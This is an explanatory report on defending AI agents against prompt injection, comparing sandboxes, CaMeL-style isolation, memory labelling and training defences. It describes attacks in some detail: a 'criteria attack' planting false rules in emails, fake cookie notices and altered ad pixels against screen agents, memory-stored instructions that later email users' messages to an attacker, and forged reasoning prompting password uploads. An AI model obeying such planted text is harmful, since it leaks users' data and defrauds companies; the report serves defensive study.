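
In Xu and colleagues' tests, CaMeL raised the average from 28,000 tokens per task to 93,700. At an invented price of $3 per million tokens, the extra cost would be

(93,700 − 28,000) × $3 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.20 per task

A container or virtual machine adds no tokens of its own, but an agent may use extra tokens looking for another way to do the task after the sandbox blocks a command.

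### Delay and memory

Many measurements of sandbox speed come from people who build a competing sandbox, and the results depend heavily on the workload. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), written by the makers of a system called Edera, reports how long it took to start a fresh container from an image already on the machine:

| Sandbox | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Docker, an ordinary container | 0.57 s |
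| gVisor | 0.68 s |
| Kata Containers, which gives each container a small virtual machine | 1.91 s |
| Firecracker, another kind of small virtual machine | 2.42 s |

If the company starts a new gVisor container for every attachment, 1,000 invoices a month add about 11 minutes of waiting in total.

Once code is running, the slowdown depends on how often the code calls the kernel. In the same tests, gVisor searched for prime numbers at almost the same speed as Docker, since arithmetic needs few system calls. Serving 10,000 requests with the web server nginx took gVisor about 15 times as long as Docker. Edera's own system built a Linux kernel 5% slower than Docker and 59% faster than gVisor. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) attributes a further slowdown in memory allocation tests to gVisor mapping memory twice, once from the program to the Sentry and once from the Sentry to the host. Firecracker's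 overhead comes mainly at the start, when it first claims memory from the host.

Much of this delay is small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, which added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads roughly 20–40% slower. Each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so neither delay made much difference.

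A process sandbox is faster still. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe one they built for Linux. On their workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to `/bin/echo`, a program that prints a line of text, while Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock for the same command. The database Redis ran at its normal speed under Sandlock but at about 76% of it under Docker. Sandlock did worse than Docker on small network messages. When a rule names particular hosts, its supervisor has to send each message on the program's behalf, which raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. Code running in Sandlock still shares the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine where hostile customers share a computer.

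The longest waits often come from fetching software. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container needing three Python packages took 17.4 seconds to be ready when nothing was stored on the machine beforehand. Downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages took 15.0 of those seconds. In a separate test, restoring a saved copy of memory with one of those packages already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. A builder can't always prepare the right copy, because in 30.8% of 6,833 agent sessions the agent imported new packages after its first turn. The invoice assistant opens the same few kinds of file every day, so one prepared image should cover nearly all its work.

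Memory can cost more than processor time. *TideSand* (2026) shows agent sandboxes using the processor in bursts but holding their memory in between. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports tests of Firecracker sandboxes on hosts limited to 8, 12 or 16 GB of memory. In those tests, a baseline without the paper's memory management ran out of memory and succeeded in only 20–70% of attempts.

*Nanvix* (2026) reports an experiment that replayed one minute of traffic from Huawei's cloud and gave every request a fresh sandbox containing a tiny web server. At its highest sustainable rate, Firecracker used 2,211 MiB of memory, or 382 MiB when it started from a saved snapshot. The paper projects that the full traffic would need 1 server with ordinary processes, 100 with Firecracker and 500 with gVisor. It calls the test slightly pathological, because cloud providers normally keep sandboxes running between requests.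 Reusing a sandbox takes far fewer resources, but an attachment could then leave something behind for the next one.

### Airlock: a separate machine for the guard

An agent that takes control of the software supervising its files and connections can ignore that supervisor's rules. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, and the processor protects each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own, so its file requests and connections go to the supervisor's machine. The supervisor checks each one against the rules and adds any real passwords after approving it.

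One test of isolation's overhead ran 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark for agents, six times each in every configuration. Mean time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Calls to the model took more than 70% of that time, and their duration barely changed. Local work, such as shell commands and file access, rose from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, or 33%.

The baseline agent already ran in a sandbox inside one protected virtual machine, so the 7% measures the delay from adding a second machine, not the total delay from isolation. No commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board that imitates those features in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. They didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct, so the result doesn't show whether the added isolation caused the agent to fail more tasks.

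In separate tests, data moved 51–70% more slowly between the two machines than between two programs in one machine. Small file writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as long, but most other file operations slowed by 14% or less.

### What administrators can no longer see

A sandbox can hide an agent from the company's own security software, as Cowork's virtual machine did. A builder can log the agent's activity from outside the sandbox, but then has to convince others that the log is genuine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) presents a sandbox meant to solve this problem. As far as its authors know, none of E2B, Anthropic's sandbox runtime and NVIDIA's OpenShell, as shipped, produces a record of access decisions that a third party can verify.

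Airlock can produce one, and Abdollahi and colleagues measured the price. The supervisor's machine sends its records to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new secure web connection waits until the ledger has its record, which takes 259 milliseconds on average. With 14.6 such connections per task, that is

14.6 × 0.259 ≈ 3.8 seconds

and the mean time per task rose by another 4%, to 95.0 seconds. The ledger holds details of connections and summaries of file access, not the agent's reasoning. If a supplier disputed a payment, the company could prove that the assistant opened the invoice and contacted the bank, but not why it accepted the total.

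### Who writes the rules

Sandlock took about 7,000 lines of code to build, and the components listed for Airlock add about 12,600 lines across firmware, operating systems and supporting software. A company can adopt such code ready-made, but rules that fit its own work are harder to find ready-made. With Airlock, the user has to list the sites an agent may reach and the files it may read or write before creating the agent. With Sandlock, a developer has to name each permitted host because the system doesn't accept wildcards.

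Wang and Zheng also leave it to the developer to divide the work into stages. Their sandbox can give one stage access to private data and another access to the network, and the kernel enforces the split. The developer still has to predict whether the stage that reads untrusted text will need the network.

Some rules have to change during a single task. Installing a software package needs network access, but the tests that run afterwards should not have it. Sandlock lets the developer write a small function that removes the access when the tests begin, but the developer has to get that code right too. The invoice assistant's rules would need to change when the company added a supplier, a supplier moved banks, or an order went above the $2,000 ceiling. This might happen every few days, and a clerk under pressure to pay a supplier shouldn't be the person who edits the list.

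People complain when a rule is too strict because the failure is visible, but a rule that is too loose causes no trouble until an attacker uses it, as happened with the approved address in Cowork. Rules therefore tend to be loosened in response to complaints, and the company needs to review them regularly to tighten them where necessary. Airlock doesn't protect against overly loose rules, since its guarantees exclude the misuse of services the user has authorised.

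### What widely used products have adopted

In an August 2026 SC Media article, a practitioner at the security company Sophos wrote that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. The practitioner added that CaMeL has no production-grade implementation. The claim about adoption is plausible, given how many tasks agents can no longer complete under these designs. But the extent of adoption is uncertain, because this is one practitioner's assessment and a vendor could have built part of such a design without describing it publicly.

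The evidence on sandboxes is better, because *Harness Engineering* draws on the source code of the agents it compares. As of July 2026, Gemini CLI supported several kinds of sandbox, including containers and gVisor. Claude Code's sandbox was optional. Hermes could send commands to a container or another machine, but it used no operating-system protection when it ran them locally. Vendors have thus adopted the form of isolation that adds milliseconds of delay, but they often leave users to switch it on.

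SC Media's article also recommends sealed tools, where a separate service, like the invoice assistant's payment service, holds the password and makes a fixed kind of call. The article reports finding no single project that fully provides this, so a company that wants it has to assemble much of it itself.

### When isolation pays for itself

All the figures in this calculation are invented except where a study is named. Suppose attackers hijack the invoice assistant once in 100,000 tasks, and isolation cuts the damage from $50,000 to $500. Isolation then saves

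($50,000 − $500) / 100,000 = $0.495 per task

It pays only if it costs less than that, including the tasks it causes to fail. The net gain per task is

h × $49,500 − c − f × L

where *h* is the hijack rate, *c* the running cost per task, *f* the share of tasks that fail because of isolation, and *L* the cost of one failure. Take *c* as $0.05, and *L* as $5 for a clerk to process the invoice by hand:

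| Hijack rate | 1% of tasks fail | 5% fail | 20% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −$0.05 | −$0.25 | −$1.00 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +$0.40 | +$0.20 | −$0.56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | +$4.85 | +$4.65 | +$3.90 |

In most of this table, the hijack rate alone determines whether isolation saves money. At one in a million, isolation loses money in every column, and at one in 10,000 it saves money in every column. The share of failed tasks changes the result only in the middle row. The company can measure that share in a trial, but it can only guess the hijack rate.

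CaMeL lost 13.4 points on MultiAgentDojo with GPT-5.5. If the invoice assistant lost as much, failed tasks alone would cost $0.67 per run, more than the $0.495 saved. A container that causes almost no tasks to fail could pay for itself even if it prevented only a small part of the damage.

The running cost of $0.05 leaves out the labour of building the system. If that costs $12,000, plus $500 a month for maintenance, the total over two years is $24,000. A company with 50,000 invoices a month would pay $0.02 per invoice, but one with 1,000 a month would pay $1.00. If one task in 100,000 is hijacked, the smaller company would also expect its first hijack after about eight years. It would do better to start with the payment ceiling and the list of approved accounts, which are cheap to build and limit the largest loss.

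An average can mislead a small company in two ways. A single loss of $50,000 might put it out of business, so it could reasonably pay more than $0.495 per task to prevent one, as people do for insurance. The hijack rate can also jump, because an attacker who finds one invoice that works can send another the next day.

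## Which functions can be safely separated

The payment ceiling and the list of approved accounts protect the company however it divides the assistant's work. To go further, it has to decide which functions to move into isolated parts, and some functions suit this much better than others. Three questions sort most of them:

1. Can software limit the output to a small set of values, or check it against something the attacker didn't write?
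2. Must later actions depend on free text that the function returns?
3. Does the function need secrets, untrusted text and an outward channel, such as email, all at once?

A function is easy to separate if the answers to the three questions are yes, no and no. The first two questions apply the idea of typed results to whole functions, and the third applies the Rule of Two to one part of a system.

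| Function | 1. Limited or checkable output? | 2. Free text steers later actions? | 3. All three at once? | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation and running code | Yes, software can repeat a sum or check its range | No | No | Yes, in a container with no network |
| Extracting fields | Yes, software can check the form and compare the values with company records | No | No | Yes, though a false value can still look plausible |
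| Retrieval | Partly, software can restrict the search to one store but can't easily judge relevance | Often, because another part reads what it finds | Only if the search query goes to an outsider | The search is, but its results stay untrusted |
| Summarising | No | Only if a model reads the summary | No | Yes, if only a person reads the summary |
| Classifying | Yes, one label from a list | No | No | Yes, but the label may be wrong |
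| Planning that depends on what is read | Partly, software can restrict each action | Yes | Often | Only for surprises that someone foresaw |
| Operating a computer by its screen | Hardly, since a click is only a position | Sometimes | Often, in a browser with open accounts | Partly, with weaker protection |
| Memory | Yes for fixed fields, no for free notes | Yes, in later sessions | Yes, spread over several sessions | Only if labels stay with the notes |
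| Checking other parts' work | Yes, approve or refuse | No | Rarely | Yes, but the same text can mislead the checker |

The test measures what a hijacked component could do to the rest of the system, but not whether the component's own answers are correct. Correct answers matter most for components that classify.

### An isolated part with false rules

A perfectly isolated classifier can still do harm. It reads one text, has no tools and returns one label, so an attacker can only make it choose the wrong label, which is the sole aim of the criteria attack.

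Liu and colleagues built this attack for three tasks: detecting spam, toxic comments and negative reviews. For spam, for example, the attacker uses a model to collect common rules of thumb for recognising it, then picks rules that a particular spam email doesn't meet. The attacker adds a passage to the email, presenting those rules as the proper test and reasoning from them to the wrong conclusion that the email is not spam.

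They used five open models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, each in turn as attacker and as victim. The spam test had 1,000 emails, half of them spam, and an attack succeeded if it changed an answer that had been correct. The defence in this table changes only the wording of the prompt:

| Attack on spam sorting | Qwen3-4B, no defence | Qwen3-4B, instruction defence | Gemma-3-27B, no defence | Gemma-3-27B, instruction defence |
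|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria attack | 92.7% | 86.9% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Combined, which changes the goal | 100% | 64.2% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Topic, which changes the goal | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 73.1% |

On Qwen3-4B, the defence weakened the Combined attack far more than the criteria attack. It had no effect on the Topic attack, which gradually leads the model to a new task and needs about twice as much text. The contrast is clearer on Gemma, where all six goal-changing attacks fell to 73.1% or lower while the criteria attack didn't change.

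Much of the effect came from the invented reasoning. When the passage gave false rules without working through them, the attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 92.7% to 59.2%. The attacker also didn't need any of the victim's data. Rules collected from 1,000 artificial emails worked on real emails 97.9% of the time when the victim model was Gemma.

To check whether the model was still doing the user's task, Liu and colleagues added small extra instructions, such as a required output format. Under the criteria attack, Gemma followed three of the four extra instructions 98% of the time. Under the other attacks, it followed none of them more than 49% of the time. A monitor that looks for a model abandoning its instructions would therefore miss the criteria attack.

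The study covers only classification tasks, and Liu and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended writing or multi-step agents. It also doesn't test any large current model or architectural isolation such as CaMeL. Larger models may well resist attacks better. Isolation alone probably wouldn't help, because the attacked model already worked like a quarantined one, reading one untrusted text and returning one of two labels.

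The revised invoice program has the same weakness because its quarantined model accepted the supplier's note that totals within 15% count as a match. If the supplier bills $460 for a $400 order, the company loses $60 even though every barrier works as designed.

The company can prevent this by having code apply the rule instead of the model, as in the earlier design where code compares the prices. But code can't verify that a consultant worked the twelve hours billed on an invoice. The company needs evidence for that from someone other than the supplier, such as a confirmation from the manager who ordered the work. Having a second model read the same invoice is a much weaker check, because the paragraph that misled the first model may also mislead the second.

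### Operating a computer by its screen

Agents that click through websites seem to need constant feedback, because each click depends on what the screen shows. Foerster and colleagues handled this by giving all their CaMeL programs for computer use the same structure. A quarantined model describes the screen, another quarantined call checks whether a prediction such as "a cookie notice is visible" is true, and the program clicks only after both steps. On 60 tasks, with three programs allowed for each, this structure and some general guidance raised the number solved from 11 to 35.

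The choice of planner affected results more than the choice of screen-reading model. With five programs per task, three very different screen-reading models solved 39, 40 and 41 of the 60 tasks. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 as planner solved 12 and Grok-4 solved 10, while weaker planners tended to leave out necessary fallbacks.

One result makes the design look better than it is. A small open model solved 24.4% of the whole benchmark without isolation and 29.0% with it, but the isolated version had three programs per task. With one program, the isolated version solved about 22% of the whole benchmark.

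Security is the harder problem. An earlier attack used a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into a branch that the planner had written for real notices. Foerster and colleagues tried to stop such attacks by having a second model confirm what the first one saw. They then altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the first model returned the wrong position with a believable explanation. The second model accepted it, even with settings strict enough to raise many false alarms. The check also raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

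This second model was never a good check by the first of the three questions, because the attacker had written part of the screen that both models read.

### Plans that must change midway

Most published tests of isolation use tasks that rarely require the agent to change its plan. In AgentDojo, for example, paying a bill stored in a file takes two steps, reading the file and sending the money, and an agent can plan both in advance. According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan after the agent has read something.

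The 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as those in AgentDojo. Each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. A defence fails the task if it ignores every instruction in outside text, or if it follows a plan that didn't allow for that step. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting agents' memory, notes that CaMeL completed none of these tasks.

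The user's request affects the risk as well. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to the text the agent will read:

- "Pay supplier 12 $400" gives the action and the details.
- "Pay this invoice" gives the action and leaves the details to the invoice.
- "Deal with this email" leaves even the action to whoever wrote the email.

The three classes are theirs, with the wording adapted to the invoice assistant. Attacks succeeded much more often on requests in the third class. They also point out that people usually delegate the details, which is the reason for having an assistant. The company can reduce this risk cheaply by giving clerks buttons for "pay", "query" and "send to a manager" instead of an empty text box.

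An isolated system can handle some changes of plan by stopping and starting again. Suppose an invoice mentions a credit note. The session that reads the invoice returns a code meaning "credit note" and the note's number, both of which software can check. The software then starts a new planner with those two values and no text from the email. This works for any unexpected case the company has listed. A clerk handles the rest, which will be a lot of invoices if the list is too short.

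### Memory that carries an injection into later sessions

Memory fails the test, but this is easy to miss because no single session looks dangerous by itself. One session might read a stranger's email and save a note. Weeks later, another session might load that note, handle private information and send mail.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an email assistant. The attacker sends one email containing a hidden instruction, which the assistant saves while reading the inbox. The instruction has no effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. A program rewrote the attacker's email until it worked, and the researchers measured success on cases the program had not seen. With no defence, up to 100% of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% on GPT-5-mini succeeded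 after 100 harmless sessions.

A model can save an instruction without acting on it, so a test has to record both. In Leong's test of 29 hosted models, 7 sent an email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more did so in some runs. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not save the attacker's rule. These results apply to the models as their providers served them during the test, and later versions could behave differently.

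Das and colleagues also compared four defences. Two keep the attacker's text out of memory, one makes it harder to retrieve in one piece, and one blocks the email that would carry the data out. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a searchable store of past conversations, the results after 100 sessions were:

| Defence | Average success on ordinary tasks | Did any kind of task fail completely? | Attacks that succeeded |
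|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | No | 85% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 89% | No | 5% |
| Save nothing from a session that read email | 71% | Yes | 5% |
| Cut every note to 80 characters | 89% | No | 30% |
| Label untrusted notes and block sending once a session has read one | 71% | Yes | 0% |

The last defence keeps its restrictions in place from one session to the next. Like other defences of this kind, it prevents the assistant from reading the inbox and then sending a reply. The zero result follows from the design, however the model behaves, as long as labels are never lost. Das and colleagues exclude the case where an agent copies untrusted text into a note labelled as trusted.

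Labels get lost easily. Fides, for example, drops its labels at the end of each run. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a case where one session saves a financial forecast in a note and a later one copies it into a report. Fides tracks only the second session, so it can't trace the forecast to its source. Both that paper's system and *MemLineage* (2026) store the label with the note.

Designers also have to decide how much text each label covers. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes two options. Giving everything from a session the label of its least trusted source keeps untrusted text from passing as trusted, but soon nearly every note counts as untrusted. Labelling each note separately keeps the memory useful, but an attacker can write text that obscures which source a note came from, so that it gets a more trusted label than it should. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure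 Autonomy* (2026) adds that text can lose its label when models paraphrase and combine what they read, and treats labelling rules that survive this as an open research problem.

PerMIT instead lets the main agent read untrusted notes one value at a time. The agent sees only a reference to each note, and a quarantined model searches the notes on its behalf. When the agent needs the text itself, a gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction to a person or another model for approval. If the value is approved, the agent can read it and change its plan.

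Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees for this design, and the proof checker Lean has verified both for a single user. Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or that someone approved for that tool. The other guarantee compares two runs that start in the same state, with the same user input and random choices, but with different untrusted notes:

display(run 1) = display(run 2) ⇒ behaviour(run 1) = behaviour(run 2)

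Here, "display" means everything the gate showed and every decision made there. So hidden text can change what the agent does only by first changing something a reviewer can see.

The guarantees leave all the judgement to the reviewer. Jiang and colleagues say that trust here means a known origin and an authorisation, not truth. Once the clerk approves an account number for the payment tool, the assistant can use it again with that tool for another invoice and another amount, so the company would still need its ceiling. In tests on Trojan Hippo, no attacks succeeded against PerMIT with language models as reviewers. But a model reviewer is a classifier reading untrusted text, so the criteria attack may work on it, and a human reviewer may develop the same approval fatigue as Claude Code's users.

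### Can one model keep its own parts separate?

All these designs isolate runs of a model from each other. A single model that could keep instructions and data apart internally would be simpler.

Two training methods try to make a model follow the user's instructions and ignore any that appear in the data. StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separate channels, marked with reserved tokens, and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. SecAlign shows the model pairs of answers to the same poisoned input and trains it to prefer the answer that follows the user over the one that follows the attacker. A successor, Meta SecAlign, applies this approach to a model with 70 billion parameters. The adaptive attacks described earlier defeated StruQ in every case tested and Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases.

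Both methods were designed for attacks that change the goal. Liu and colleagues measured what happens when the goal stays the same:

| Defence and task | Criteria attack | Best of six goal-changing attacks |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, toxic comments | 47.3% | 18.1% |
| StruQ, negative reviews | 56.1% | 11.0% |
| StruQ, spam | 58.9% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign, toxic comments | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| SecAlign, negative reviews | 22.8% | 3.7% |
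| SecAlign, spam | 55.3% | 84.8% |

The criteria attack did better in four of the six rows, but SecAlign held it to 15.2% on toxic comments. An isolated classifier without such training might not do as well, because sandboxing, unlike training, can't improve a judgement made inside a call.

The work on role confusion helps explain why training falls short. Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that perceives where a text came from and one that has only memorised what attacks look like. Their evidence points to memorisation. When they put the user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags and ran their probes on four open models, the probes still gave the messages a 76–88% probability of coming from the user.

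They also wrote fake reasoning in a model's own style and hid it, with an order to upload a file of passwords, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. The order alone worked 0–2% of the time on all but one of the models. With the fake reasoning, it worked 56–70% of the time on all of them. The probes' average estimate of the likelihood that text was the model's own thoughts was 79% for forged reasoning and 68% for its real reasoning.

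A model could learn to discount text that sounds like reasoning, but Ye and colleagues argue that it would then also have to discount its own reasoning. Some researchers build the source of a text into its embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. An attacker can't change this signal by writing different text, but the model still has to learn to use it. Probes could show whether it has, though Ye and colleagues have so far used their probes only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

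Another approach tries to confine an ability to one part of a network. During training, examples that teach the ability change only certain weights, which the developer can later switch off. In principle, the company could run its reading model with the ability to write payment calls removed. But other parts of the network might learn the same ability, and the developer could check for that only by testing. Even a perfect removal would limit only what the model can do, and malicious text could still mislead its reasoning. Taking away the payment tool is simpler and more reliable.

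Training makes good answers more likely on the training examples and, usually, on inputs that resemble them. Nobody can list the inputs on which it fails, and an attacker can search for them. A sandbox blocks actions regardless of the model's intentions. If a container has no network connection, the code inside can't send data out. The sandbox may have a bug that an attacker can exploit, but an engineer can fix it, and the attacker can't get past the sandbox just by writing more persuasive text.

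### The dispute over how much can be separated

Foerster and colleagues argue that better planners will make most computer-use tasks separable. They found that tasks that seem to depend on what the agent sees are often predictable enough to plan in advance, and that success depended mainly on the planner's reasoning. They therefore expect plan-first agents to become more useful as models improve, without changes to the architecture.

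The AgentDojo count partly supports this view. If only 6 of the 97 tasks need a new plan, those tasks can account for at most about 6 of the nearly 30 points that CaMeL lost with GPT-4o. The rest of the loss had other causes, such as faulty programs, missing branches or strict policies. A better planner could fix the first two.

The opposing view is that an agent is useful because what it reads can change what it does. *AgentDyn* argues that real tasks are increasingly open-ended and full of instructions that an agent should follow. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that if untrusted notes in memory had no influence, the agent would fail legitimate tasks whose next step depends on something it recalls. On this view, plan-first agents will always score low on such tasks because of their design.

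The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of dependence. Sometimes the planner doesn't know which of several familiar things will happen, such as whether a page will ask for a login or an invoice will match. A stronger planner can prepare for more of these cases, so the first view is probably right about them. In other tasks, the user wants somebody else's text to decide the steps, for example when an agent installs a program by following the manual on a website. No planner can write out those steps in advance, so the agent has to read the manual, and the company can only limit what the agent can do afterwards.

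The benchmarks can't show how much work is of the second kind, because the proportion depends on how their tasks were designed. Every task in AgentDyn requires a new plan, while AgentDojo's tasks hardly ever do. Das and colleagues say that no public dataset yet records what people ask of email assistants with memory. Existing logs from companies that run such assistants would help a great deal, because someone could go through a few thousand finished tasks and count how often the agent took a step that only the outside text had suggested.

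The invoice company could do this itself with the 200 invoices a clerk has already handled. Someone would note each invoice where the clerk did something that a program written beforehand could not have included. If there were only five, the company could isolate the planner and give those five to a person. If there were eighty, the isolated assistant would pass two in five invoices back to the clerk.
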